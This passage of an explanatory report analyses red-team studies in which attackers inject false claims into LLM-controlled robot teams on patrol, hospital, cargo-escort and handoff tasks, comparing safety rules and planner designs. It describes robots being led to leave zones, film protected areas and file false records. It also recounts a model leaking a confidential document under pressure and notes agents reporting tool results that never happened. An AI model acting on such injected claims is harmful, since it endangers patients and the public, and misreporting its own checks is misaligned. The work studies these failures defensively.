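In a warehouse, the equivalent would be a false report that still circulates after the visitor has left. It would do no damage while every robot keeps to its zone, but it could if a manager later allows robots to enter empty zones or replaces some of them with robots that run on a different model. Neither study tested this.

### The same patrol under two kinds of planner

In the air and ground patrol, six ground robots cover the aisles and three drones cover the corridors along the high shelves, each in its own zone. Both planner designs ran this task with the same models and rules, so any difference between their results is probably due to the design.

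With the rules in place and an outside attacker, the average run looked like this:

| | Took up the claim (of 9) | Left their zone (of 9) | $C_{act}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, planner first | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, planner in the loop | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, planner first | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, planner in the loop | 6.6 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B, planner first | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.98 |
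| Qwen3-235B, planner in the loop | 7.6 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

Qwen3's robots scored 93.3 on the local test for this task. Almost all of them left their zones under the planner-first design, but almost none did with the planner in the loop.

The uptake column suggests that the planner protected the teams in two ways. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, few robots took up the claim. With Qwen3 and GPT-4o, the claim spread to most of the team but had little effect, presumably because the planner seldom turned it into an assignment that crossed a boundary.

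With GPT-4o under the planner-first design, an average of 6.2 robots took up the claim and 6.2 left their zones. In ground patrol, all six robots took up the claim, but an average of only 1.6 left. This difference fits the suspicion that an opening plan lends authority to the messages that follow it. But the warehouse team is also larger and includes drones, so the plan is not the only possible cause.

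Averaging the three models brings in the attacker's position as well:

| $C_{act}$, air and ground patrol | Outside, no rules | Outside, rules | Inside, no rules | Inside, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner first | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Planner in the loop | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Against an outside attacker, a team with the planner in the loop and no safety rules (0.33) did much better than a planner-first team with the rules (0.88). If a builder could do only one, keeping the planner in the loop would be a better choice than adding the rules, at least against outside attackers.

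The planner alone gave very little protection against an inside attacker. Without the rules, $C_{act}$ was 0.75 with the planner in the loop and 0.80 with the planner first. This makes sense because the planner depends on feedback from the robots, and an inside attacker sends that feedback. In the planner-in-the-loop patrol, 92.8% to 98.9% of the controlled robot's messages got a response, and 87.7% to 97.9% led to an action or a further message.

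The 0.75 calls for some caution, however, because five of the six inside conditions without rules ended at exactly 30 weighted violations out of 40 slots. That looks like a ceiling built into the attack, and it could hide a real difference between the designs.

The rules did far more against the inside attacker than the planner did. They cut $C_{act}$ by half under the planner-first design and by two thirds with the planner in the loop. In ground patrol, by contrast, the rules did nothing against an inside attacker for two of the three models.

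### The case where the rules stopped everything

In one condition on this patrol, GPT-4o with the planner-first design and an inside attacker, the rules cut violations from 30 of 40 slots to 0. Runs with the rules lasted 73.2 rounds on average, compared with 18 without them, so the attacker had plenty of opportunity. An average of 3.6 of the eight other robots took up the attacker's claim, but none left its zone.

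So a safety prompt can remain effective across a whole team under sustained attack, even when some of the robots have accepted the false claim. Any explanation of why prompts fail must be consistent with this result.

The same model, with the same rules and design, did badly against the weaker attacker, an outsider who could only talk to the entry robot. This attacker caused 31 violations in 45 slots, a $C_{act}$ of 0.69. The confused deputy problem could explain this result, but the inside attacker's messages already came from a teammate and caused no violations.

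A possible explanation is that the entry robot tailors the claim to the job when rephrasing it, while the inside attacker uses prepared messages. The difference could also be due to chance, since each figure comes from five runs. The experiment wasn't set up to tell these explanations apart. Still, the result shows that an inside attacker is not reliably more harmful than an outside one, although the inside attacker was stronger on average over the whole study.

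### Ranking the three designs

Averaged across all models, attackers and prompts, $C_{act}$ was 0.895 for peer messaging, about 0.61 for planner first and 0.344 for planner in the loop. There is good support for only half of the ranking these averages suggest, in which peer messaging is the least safe design, followed by planner first and then planner in the loop.

Peer messaging never ran on the same tasks as the planner designs, so the difference in their scores may reflect the tasks, which vary widely in how easily they go wrong. The planner-first design averaged 0.77 on patrol and 0.46 on the handoff, a gap about as large as the overall gap between it and peer messaging.

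The extra weight on camera violations worsens the problem by pushing some hospital scores up to 1.50. Leaving out the hospital lowers the peer messaging average from 0.895 to 0.83.

Comparing only the patrol tasks is fairer, though still not a controlled test. Peer messaging averaged 0.88 on ground patrol. On the air and ground patrol, the planner-first design averaged 0.77 and the planner-in-the-loop design averaged 0.37. But among teams that had the rules and faced an outside attacker, planner-first did worse (0.88) than peer messaging (0.71). It is therefore unclear whether an opening plan makes a team safer than no plan. The evidence that keeping the planner in the loop is safer than using it only at the start is much stronger, because those two designs ran on the same tasks.

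Research on software agents supports the same conclusion. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared teams in which some agents made errors. Accuracy fell by 5.5% in teams with an agent ranked above the others, by 10.5% in teams of equals and by 23.7% in teams where each agent passed its work to the next.

The paper attributes the design's success to the higher-level agent's position, since that agent sees several agents' answers to the same subtask and can notice when one is wrong. A patrol planner may not have several answers to compare. If robot 1 is the only robot near zone B, the planner has only one report about that zone. The planner can still refuse to send a robot across a boundary, which is perhaps why the design worked well on a task with a simple rule.

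The safer design, planner in the loop, was also the most capable when Chen and colleagues compared the designs in 2023 with no attacker present. When moving boxes through a warehouse, it succeeded in 62.5% of runs, compared with 5% for planner first and none for peer messaging. The size of that gap is probably out of date, because they used the GPT-4 of mid-2023, which could read only about 8,000 tokens at once, and counted a run as a failure if the robots' discussion exceeded that limit. Long discussions are much less of a problem for current models.

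But once a central planner accepts a false claim, the effects can reach robots that never received it. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* describes a fleet of warehouse transport robots in which one language model receives outside messages. Route-planning software then plans the robots' paths one at a time, each avoiding the paths already reserved. If the language model accepts a report of an obstacle that isn't there, the software reroutes a robot near the supposed obstacle, the new route blocks another robot's path, and the changes spread through the fleet. The robots may take longer routes or get in each other's way, and the software may wrongly classify a delivery as impossible. Similar disruption could occur in a patrol team with a $C_{act}$ of zero, because a robot that takes a needless detour inside its own zone breaks no rule.

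## Privacy protection: cameras in a hospital

In the hospital task, three four-legged robots move around a simulated hospital and message each other directly. They can use their cameras, but some areas are protected because filming there could expose sensitive information. A patrol robot breaks its rule just by crossing a line, but a hospital robot can commit two separate violations, first by entering a protected area and then by switching on its camera there. A robot that enters but keeps its camera off has committed one of the two.

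A model that judges the camera command by itself, without considering where the previous command took the robot, can miss the problem.

### A rule that depends on permission

A hospital can't easily ban cameras on its robots because many of their jobs involve looking at things, so any rule about filming needs a condition. Suppose a ward forbids robots to film in an occupied room without a nurse's approval. Like the warehouse robot that drove into zone B, a robot can apply this rule correctly and still film a patient if a teammate wrongly reports that the room is empty or that the nurse has agreed.

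These conditions are also hard to check. No sensor shows whether a nurse gave approval or what the approval covered. A robot could look inside a room to see whether it is empty, but the rule restricts looking inside. So the robot has to rely on what someone else tells it, and the source matters a great deal.

*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday situations between people and robots, includes a rule that a robot must knock and get permission before entering a closed private room. In its example, the robot knocks, asks to come in and, when the person says no, relays its question from the doorway. The permission comes from the person whose privacy is at stake. This would often fail on a hospital ward because the patient may be asleep or sedated. The robot would then need a way to verify that an approval came from the staff.

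### Results for the three models

In their August 2026 study, Huang and colleagues obtained these results on the hospital task:

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_{sec}$, no rules | 57.5 | 65.8 | 64.2 |
| $S_{sec}$, rules | 88.3 | 96.7 | 94.2 |
| $C_{act}$, outside attacker, no rules | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| $C_{act}$, outside attacker, rules | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| $C_{act}$, inside attacker, no rules | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
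| $C_{act}$, inside attacker, rules | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Slots violated, inside attacker, rules (of 4) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The rules raised every model's local safety score by about 30 points. They did little harm to ordinary work, except that GPT-3.5-Turbo's score for harmless actions fell from 73.3 to 66.7.

Although those local gains were nearly equal, the team results differed widely. Against an outside attacker, the rules cut $C_{act}$ by 29% for GPT-4o, by 17% for Qwen3 and not at all for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Against an inside attacker, the reductions were 20%, 7% and zero, respectively. Every robot took up the attacker's claim in every condition, with or without the rules. This is less surprising given that each robot in a team of three had only two teammates to hear from, and the outside attacks lasted between 25 and 66 rounds on average.

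Against an inside attacker, the rules delayed GPT-4o's first violation from round 2 to around round 31. In a real hospital, a delay like that might give a nurse time to notice a robot behaving oddly. With the rules, Qwen3's first violation still came between rounds 4 and 5, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's in round 2.

### How the score reaches 1.50

With an inside attacker, the score covers only the two robots that the attacker doesn't control. Each can enter a protected area and use its camera there, which makes four unsafe action slots. Entering after a message directly from the attacker's robot has a weight of 1, and camera use, with its extra step, has a weight of 2. If both robots do both things at full severity, the score is

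$$C_{act} = \frac{(1 + 2) + (1 + 2)}{4} = \frac{6}{4} = 1.5$$

A score of 1.50 here therefore means that every possible violation happened. For the patrol robots, the equivalent score is 1.00, which means that every robot left its zone after hearing directly from the attacker's robot.

With an outside attacker there are five slots instead of four, and the entry robot apparently counts only for entering. If the other two robots did everything after hearing directly from the entry robot, the score would be 7/5, or 1.40. Qwen3 scored 0.76 with the rules, a little over half of that.

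### Entering and filming counted separately

$C_{act}$ combines entering a protected area with using a camera there, which hides a large difference between the two. The published totals are enough to separate them. If $e$ is the number of entries and $f$ is the number of times a robot used its camera in a protected area, the unweighted count of violations is $e + f$ and the weighted total is $e + 2f$. For Qwen3 with the rules and an outside attacker, the five runs produced 17 violations and a weighted total of 19, which means 15 entries and 2 camera uses.

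This assumes that every violation had full severity and that no entry earned extra weight from a longer chain of messages. The assumption gives a possible answer in all twelve conditions, so it is probably close to right. Adding up the three models gives:

| | Entries | Camera use |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker, no rules | 40 of 45 | 5 of 30 |
| Outside attacker, rules | 35 of 45 | 3 of 30 |
| Inside attacker, no rules | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
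| Inside attacker, rules | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The outside attacker usually got robots to enter protected areas but rarely got them to film, while the inside attacker almost always got them to do both. With the rules in place, robots used their cameras in 3 of 30 cases when the attacker was outside the team and in 26 of 30 when the attacker was inside it. The rules prevented only a handful of violations against either attacker, and none of the entries that the inside attacker caused.

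The contrast is clearest with GPT-3.5-Turbo. By this estimate, neither of the entry robot's teammates filmed anything in the outside attacks, which averaged about 54 rounds. When the attacker controlled a robot, both teammates entered and filmed in every run, and each run took six rounds.

One possible reason is that the inside attacker knows what the team's messages and actions look like, so it can mention the camera in the usual terms. An outside attacker needs the entry robot to pass on both steps, and the robot may be more likely to pass on a report about a room than a message about filming. The logs can't confirm or rule out this explanation. The combined score also doesn't show that an outside attacker rarely got images of patients, which matters to a builder who is mainly worried about those images.

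### The May 2026 hospital results

The earlier study by Huang and colleagues tested three models on the hospital task, always with the rules in the prompt and with an attacker who relied mostly on jailbreak prompts:

| Model | Local safety score | Obedience | Infectiousness | Rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.52 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 8.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 7.8 |
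| Kimi-K2 | 97.86 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Kimi-K2 had a local safety score of 97.86, but its entry robot carried out almost every input it accepted. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 28 points higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo on the local test, but its infectiousness was nearly the same.

Infectiousness combines partial and complete violations, because a robot that enters a protected area without using its camera gets part of its possible score. An infectiousness of 0.52 therefore does not mean that about half of the other robots filmed someone.

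### Other tests of privacy in physical settings

Other researchers have examined how models handle privacy when no teammate is spreading a false claim. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots to rate robot tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. All four rejected a task labelled as sexual predation, but two, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and a chatbot running Llama 2, accepted a task plainly described as regularly photographing a shower room.

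The description named a place and an action but not the abuse. Messages between robots also often mention only a room and a task to do there, so the receiving model has to infer that the combination is a violation.

King's College London's announcement of the study, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), calls such robots "currently unsafe" for general use. The evidence for "currently" was weak, because the chatbots dated from December 2023, the test collected ratings without moving a robot, and each chatbot rated each task only once under each version of the prompt. The announcement also groups tasks that models rated acceptable with tasks they rated only feasible, although a model can rate a task feasible and still rate it unacceptable. The announcement's advice that a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot in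 a care setting is easier to defend, because tests of newer models also found serious failures.

Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, gave 16 models structured text descriptions of rooms and what was happening in them. Whether an action was intrusive depended on the situation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the most suitable of three actions, as rated by five people, 59% of the time. Some models rated it neutral for a robot to continue its patrol past a private conversation in a hospital corridor.

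In another part of the test, the models received clues that someone wanted an object kept private, followed by an instruction to move everything in that spot. Their plans disturbed the private object in 71% to 98% of trials. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did so in 78% of trials, but it avoided the violation every time when it only had to choose among three given actions. This resembles the gap between $S_{sec}$ and $C_{act}$, in that a model can recognise a violation presented as a choice and still commit it during a task.

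A follow-up, *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), replaced the written descriptions with images, video and sound. None of the 12 models tested chose the most suitable action more than 65% of the time. When a command conflicted with someone's earlier wish for privacy, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, selected exactly the right actions in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for random guessing. Gemini 3 Flash selected every available action, including the one that violated privacy, in more than half of cases.

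Replacing the sound with text made little difference overall, so poor sound recognition was not the main cause. Some of the stronger models also made the opposite mistake, knocking at an empty office or putting off cleaning it. The two studies share authors, scenarios and human ratings, so they should count as one line of evidence, which the second study extended.

These models had to infer the limits on their own, whereas the hospital robots were given written rules at every step. That should have made the robots' job easier, but they also faced an attacker. The percentages therefore can't show how much of the hospital result comes from weak judgement about privacy and how much from trust in teammates. They do suggest that builders should not rely on a model's own sense of privacy to fill gaps in the rules. None of these results come from the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

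*Butter-Bench* (2025) reports a smaller case in an office. The testers made the model running a robot believe its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for an image of a confidential document on an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent an image, perhaps without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 avoided sending pictures but disclosed the laptop's location. Though only an anecdote, this shows that a robot can reveal private information in words after refusing to send a photograph.

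### What the hospital experiment leaves out

A robot on a ward could likewise disclose private information without using a slot that $C_{act}$ counts, for example by telling a teammate which patient is in a room or what is written on a chart. Conversely, the score counts all camera use in a protected area equally, so a picture of a blank wall would be a violation just as a picture of a medical record would. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether an image would have shown a person, whether the system stored it or who could have seen it.

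There were no real patients or staff either. People might close a door, tell the robot to leave or pick it up, or they might wave it through because it looks as if it belongs there. Huang and colleagues list privacy among the tasks that most need testing on real robots. They ran the hospital task only with peer messaging, so it is unknown whether a planner would have kept robots out of protected areas, as it did in the patrol task. The hospital runs also did not include their software for labelling unverified claims.

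The most useful missing comparison is with a camera lock outside the language model. Separate software could track the robot's position and cut power to the camera inside protected areas, regardless of the model's assessment of the room or the command it issued. With the inside attacker, a perfect lock would have prevented all the camera violations but not the entries, giving a calculated, untested $C_{act}$ of 2/4, or 0.50, instead of 1.20 to 1.50. A real lock would need accurate positions and an up-to-date map of the protected areas. If robots could change that map by reporting that a room was no longer in use, a false report could also unlock the camera.

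## Public safety: escorting hazardous cargo

In the escort task, five four-legged robots move hazardous cargo in formation through a simulated site and message each other directly. Only one of them, the carrier, may handle the cargo. The formation is meant to stop anyone from steering the carrier into an unsafe or restricted area. A robot breaks the rules if it leaves its place in the formation or handles the cargo without permission.

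### A rule that depends on everyone else

A patrol robot can compare its position with a fixed boundary, but an escort robot needs to know where the other four are to tell whether it is in formation. It may have to rely on messages from teammates it can't see. A robot at the back also can't see whether the corridor ahead is open, and no sensor shows whether someone has authorised a detour. The team therefore needs shared beliefs about its positions, route and clearance to proceed, and no single robot can confirm all of them.

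Suppose robot 1 leads, the carrier is in the middle and robot 5 is at the rear. Robot 1 reports that the planned corridor is blocked and that staff have cleared a side passage. Both statements are false, but all the robots behind it except robot 5 turn into the passage. Robot 5 doubts the report and keeps to the planned route, so it is the one that has left the formation.

On patrol, a robot that ignored a false report and stayed in place never broke its rule. In an escort, once most of the team has moved, the formation rule gives a robot that doubts the report a reason to follow. Its best option may be to get everyone to stop, but the others would have to believe that message too. The experiments did not separately test this effect of the formation rule.

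### Perfect local scores, poor team results

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues obtained these escort results:

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_{sec}$, no rules | 51.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| $S_{sec}$, rules | 86.7 | 100 | 100 |
| $C_{act}$, outside attacker, no rules | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| $C_{act}$, outside attacker, rules | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| $C_{act}$, inside attacker, no rules | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
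| $C_{act}$, inside attacker, rules | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| First violation, outside attacker, rules (round) | 24.8 | 4 | 4 |
| First violation, inside attacker, rules (round) | 2 | 27 | 14 |

With the rules in their prompts, GPT-4o and Qwen3 both had perfect local scores. Yet over five runs, the outside attacker caused 22 of 30 possible violations with GPT-4o and 26 with Qwen3. The first violation came in round 4 on average for both models, as it did without the rules. All five robots adopted the claim in every outside attack.

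Averaged over the three models, the rules removed 82% of the local shortfall in this task but only 11% of the spread from an outside attacker. Across all five tasks, the figures were 75% and 25%, so the gap between the local test and team behaviour was wider than usual in this task.

GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest local score and the least spread from an outside attacker, about two violations per run with or without the rules. It may have been worse at turning an outsider's loosely worded claim into a specific movement. Caution probably doesn't explain the result, because an inside attacker got the same model to commit every possible violation in every run.

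With the rules, GPT-4o also had a local score of 100 on ground patrol, where its $C_{act}$ against an outside attacker was only 0.27. The difference weakly suggests that a fixed boundary is easier to defend than a rule about teammates' positions, but the two tasks differ in other ways and Qwen3 did badly on both.

The combined score doesn't show how often a robot mishandled the cargo, which is what matters most to the public. The slot counts suggest one formation slot for each robot and one cargo slot for the team. GPT-4o had violations in 22 of the 30 slots. The eight slots without violations could include the cargo slot in all five runs or in none, so the published totals do not show whether the rules protected the cargo.

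### What five runs can show

For Qwen3, $C_{act}$ against an outside attacker was 0.87 with the rules and 0.83 without them, a difference of one violation (26 out of 30 instead of 25). A 95% confidence interval that treats the slots as independent runs from a reduction of about 16 percentage points to an increase of about 22, but the slots are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

These runs therefore can't show that the rules made Qwen3's team worse, and they can't exclude a modest benefit. A large benefit is unlikely, because the team committed 26 violations with the rules in place, and rules that halved the violations would have left about 12 or 13.

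Only four slots across the five runs stayed free of violations, so at least one run had a violation in every slot, despite the rules and the model's perfect local score.

### Why GPT-4o did better against the inside attacker

With the rules, $C_{act}$ for GPT-4o's team fell from 1.04 to 0.32 against the inside attacker, but only from 1.00 to 0.73 against the outside attacker. The outside attacker therefore did more than twice as much damage when the rules were in place, despite having less access. GPT-4o showed the same reversal on the planner-first patrol, but not on ground patrol or in the hospital, so it isn't a general trait of the model.

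The outside attack's score has one extra slot because it includes the entry robot's own behaviour, but this does not explain the difference. Even if the entry robot committed one violation in every run, the other slots would still have 17 violations out of 25, or 0.68. The inside attacker did not run out of time either, since its runs averaged 63.6 rounds, compared with 46.4 for the outside attacker.

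The remaining explanations are conjecture. The entry robot may have adapted the claim to the job when rephrasing it, as on the planner-first patrol. Some of the inside attacker's prepared messages may also resemble the open requests that GPT-4o refuses in the local test.

The need to keep formation during an escort may also explain the difference between the attacks. The outside attack can make the entry robot move, and a teammate that follows it may appear to be keeping formation. The inside attack, as Huang and colleagues describe it, works through messages, so the other robots may have had no moving teammate to follow. Chance could also account for part of the difference. The experiment did not give the team identical messages from both positions, which would help separate these explanations.

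The rules helped Qwen3 against the inside attacker slightly more than the change in $C_{act}$ indicates. $C_{act}$ fell only from 1.00 to 0.96, but the average number of violated slots fell from five out of five to four. Most of this improvement does not show in $C_{act}$ because some of the remaining violations followed relayed claims, which count for more. The first violation also came later, in round 14 instead of round 2.

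### The May 2026 escort results

The May study by Huang and colleagues tested three models on the escort:

| Model | Local safety score | Obedience | Infectiousness | Rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87.9 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 5.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 3.0 |

Kimi-K2 had a perfect local score, but its entry robot carried out every attacker input it accepted. The local score was therefore little help in predicting what would happen once the robot accepted an input.

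Among these three models, a better local score went with less spread, but the effect was small. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 40 points lower than Kimi-K2 on the local test, but its infectiousness was only 0.08 higher.

For all three models, escort runs were shorter than patrol or hospital runs, possibly because robots that must stay coordinated have to respond quickly to each other's messages. However, Kimi-K2's 3.0 rounds should not be compared with the August figures. A May run with Kimi-K2 also took almost 13 steps, so a round in May probably covers more than the single message that counts as a round in August.

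### What a perfect refusal score means for a safety engineer

A perfect score is good evidence that a model knows the rule and applies it when someone openly asks it to break the rule. A low score would be a good reason to reject the model. But an engineer needs to know much more to decide whether to let five such robots escort hazardous cargo.

Part of the problem is that the test is small. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but the August scores are consistent with 120 pass-or-fail trials. A model that passes all 120 could still have a true failure rate of about 2.5%. At that rate, a run of 46 rounds would have a 69% chance of at least one failure, assuming messages fail independently.

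But the first failure would then take about 40 rounds on average, and GPT-4o's team had its first violation in round 4. A small sample therefore can't be the main explanation. The difference between requests and claims is a more likely one.

The score also depends on which requests are tested. In the May study, models handled standardised attack prompts well but failed more often on jailbreaks collected from real use. The score also has to be read alongside usefulness, because a robot that never moved would resist every unsafe request. GPT-4o scored 63.3 for harmless actions on the escort with the rules, the lowest such score with rules in the August study. The rules did not cause this, as it scored 53.3 without them.

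*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that a team's safety cannot be inferred from the safety of its members, because two agents may reach a forbidden goal by combining their capabilities even if neither can reach it alone. In the smallest case, there are three capabilities, and having two of them unlocks the third. In an escort, one robot can report that a place is cleared for handling, and the carrier can handle the cargo. If a dangerous outcome needs both, testing either robot alone would miss it.

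*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion even for agents that have each been proved safe. Its broader result is that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent is safe. That result concerns agents that can write and run arbitrary programs, so it applies less directly to escort robots, which choose from a short list of actions.

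The two proofs rule out a guarantee of safety. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Gradient Institute, 2025) gives organisations the same warning: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Neither proof predicts how often a team will fail or implies that improving individual robots is useless, and the rules did reduce violations in GPT-4o's team.

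Liu and colleagues recommend measuring an attack's success separately at each stage, from accepting the malicious input to planning, issuing an action and changing the physical world. A refusal score covers only the start of this process. Measuring every stage of an attack on an escort would mean recording what each robot accepted about the route, what it planned, and where it and the cargo ended up.

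### Sending a robot to check the route

If the danger comes from false beliefs about the route, an obvious remedy is to send a robot to inspect it. The warehouse fleet experiment in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* measured the overhead of such a check. After a language model had accepted a false report of obstacles, software sent selected robots to inspect the supposed obstacles, rerouted the robots that would otherwise reach them too soon, and let the rest continue.

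When the supposed obstacles lay on every robot's path, teams of six, nine and twelve robots that checked the report avoided 81% to 89% of the extra travel that believing it would have caused. A team of three had 65% more extra travel when it checked the report than when it believed it, because it had too few robots to spare one for the inspection.

An escort resembles this difficult case because all five robots share one route. Extra distance may be acceptable when the cargo is hazardous, but a scout also has to leave the formation. The builder could add an exception for scouts, but a false claim that robot 2 is scouting would then look like a valid reason to break formation. Huang and colleagues did not test their message-checking software on the escort, so its effect there is unknown.

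### Harm inferred from simulated actions

Both escort experiments took place entirely in simulation, so the harm to the public is an inference from where the robots moved and which commands they issued. A robot out of position does not injure anyone by itself, and a real site would probably have supervisors who could intervene. But delayed messages and inaccurate position estimates could make a real formation harder to hold.

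Liu and colleagues propose moving from standard simulators to tests with realistic sensor conditions, and only then to complete robots. For risky physical tests they recommend safety cages, low speeds, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. A stop that any robot could trigger would also let the doubtful robot at the rear halt the team without persuading the others. But a false alarm could then leave the cargo in a crowded area, so choosing where to stop would also require reliable information.

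## Secure handoff: matching items to the robots allowed to carry them

In the secure handoff task, eight four-legged robots match items to carriers, meaning the robots allowed to receive them. A robot can inspect an item or a carrier, report what it found, and request or approve a handoff. It can observe much of what it needs to know, so it can check many claims before repeating them. An escort robot, by contrast, often can't see the corridor or the teammates that its rules refer to.

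A violation is a false report, an unauthorised handoff, or matching an item to a robot that isn't allowed to carry it. Huang and colleagues ran the task under both planner designs in their August 2026 study.

### One honest handoff

Suppose robot 2 has a 9 kg battery to pass on, robot 5 is free to take it, and robot 1 approves handoffs.

| Step | Message | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 inspects the item | "Item 14 is a 9 kg battery" | The inspection result |
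| Robot 2 inspects the carrier | "Robot 5 can carry 12 kg and may carry batteries" | The inspection result |
| Robot 2 requests the handoff | "Requesting to pass item 14 to robot 5" | Both reports, about this item and this carrier |
| Robot 1 approves | "Handoff of item 14 approved" | Both inspection results, and robot 1's authority to approve |

Only the first two messages report direct observations. The other two rely on those reports, so robot 1 can approve the transfer of a battery it has never seen.

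Liu and colleagues argue that a robot receiving a claim has to establish who issued it, whether the issuer has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. Robot 1 can settle the first two fairly easily, because robot 2 sent the reports and is responsible for reporting on items it holds. The third depends on the inspection results. If robot 2 skipped the inspection and wrote down what a visitor told it, robot 1 could approve a transfer to a robot that can't carry the battery.

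### When the harm is a record

In the patrol task, a false report adds nothing to $C_{act}$ if it doesn't cause a robot to move, but in the handoff task, a false report, request or approval counts as a violation even if no robot moves. This makes sense because the team treats these messages as the state of the job, and an approval permits a robot to release the item.

*PCM* (2026), a proposal for software agents to exchange messages that carry proof of their claims, makes the same point about software-only teams. It warns that a false claim, once accepted, becomes a premise for every agent downstream. It adds that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so an agent's account of its own check is weak evidence even when nobody has attacked the agent. A handoff robot could therefore create a false inspection record without being attacked.

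On patrol, a $C_{act}$ of 0.20 means that robots crossed boundaries. Because secure handoff counts records, the same score there could mean that items went to the wrong carriers, or that robots wrote a few false reports without handing over any items. The published totals combine the three kinds of violation, so they don't show which happened.

### Results for both planner designs

The safety rules raised the average local safety score by 33.3 points, the largest gain of the five tasks. GPT-4o rose from 65.6 to 100 and Qwen3 from 67.8 to 100. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 27.8 to 61.1, but it still complied with nearly four in ten requests to break the rules in its prompt.

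The team results were as follows:

| $C_{act}$ | Outside, no rules | Outside, rules | Inside, no rules | Inside, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, planner first | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, planner first | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-235B, planner first | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, planner in the loop | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, planner in the loop | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
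| Qwen3-235B, planner in the loop | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Averaged over the six rows, the rules cut the spread from an outside attacker by 47% and from an inside attacker by 35%. On the escort, local safety improved by a slightly larger proportion, but the rules cut the spread from an outside attacker by only 11%.

The lowest score in the table, 0.02 for GPT-4o with the planner in the loop, is one violation in five runs. The rules account for only a little of this low score, since the same teams committed just four violations without them. On average, only one of the eight robots adopted the claim, and 93% of the rounds were messages from the attacker to the entry robot, so most of these attacks apparently never got into the team.

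The rules made a much bigger difference to GPT-4o under the planner-first design, where an inside attacker caused 30 violations without them and 2 with them. The number of other robots that accepted the claim fell from 5.4 to 0.6 out of seven. On ground patrol, GPT-4o's robots had mostly accepted the outside attacker's claim but stayed put. Here, the rules seem to have made them reject the claim.

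The rules did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo in the same setting. Its $C_{act}$ was 0.90 with and without them, calculated from identical totals in runs of 15 rounds. An average run had violations in seven of the ten slots, and some of these violations followed relayed claims. A model that accepts many open requests to break its rules is unlikely to resist the same requests from a teammate, so the local test did at least identify the worst model on this task.

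The other two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3, both scored 100, but against an inside attacker with the planner first, Qwen3's teams committed 18 violations and GPT-4o's committed 2.

Qwen3's weighted violation total, $C_{act}$, against an outside attacker with the planner first was 0.22 in both versions of the prompt. Violations fell from 13 to 10 out of 60, but a difference of three over five runs could easily be chance. Qwen3 also had less room to improve, because its score without the rules was already the lowest of the three models under that design.

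### What the planner added

Keeping the planner in the loop protected teams from an outside attacker even without the safety rules on the air and ground patrol, but not on the handoff. Without the rules, the average $C_{act}$ against an outside attacker on the handoff was 0.46 with the planner in the loop and 0.41 with the planner first. With the rules, it was 0.18 with the planner in the loop and 0.28 with the planner first.

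One likely reason is that a handoff planner relies mainly on the robots' feedback to determine what an item is and which robots can carry it, so a false report can change the information it plans with. A patrol planner, by contrast, can avoid sending a robot across a fixed boundary whatever the robots report. The worst handoff result against an outside attacker was for GPT-3.5-Turbo with the planner in the loop and no rules, where runs averaged violations in 10.6 of 12 slots.

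Keeping the planner in the loop could even be a disadvantage. With the rules in place, an inside attacker caused nine violations in GPT-4o's teams with the planner in the loop and two under the planner-first design. Under the planner-first design, the robot that receives a false report can check it against its own rules and inspect the item. With the planner in the loop, that robot may see only an assignment. This explanation is a guess, the difference is small, and the other two models did better with the planner in the loop.

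### How the need for evidence slows a claim

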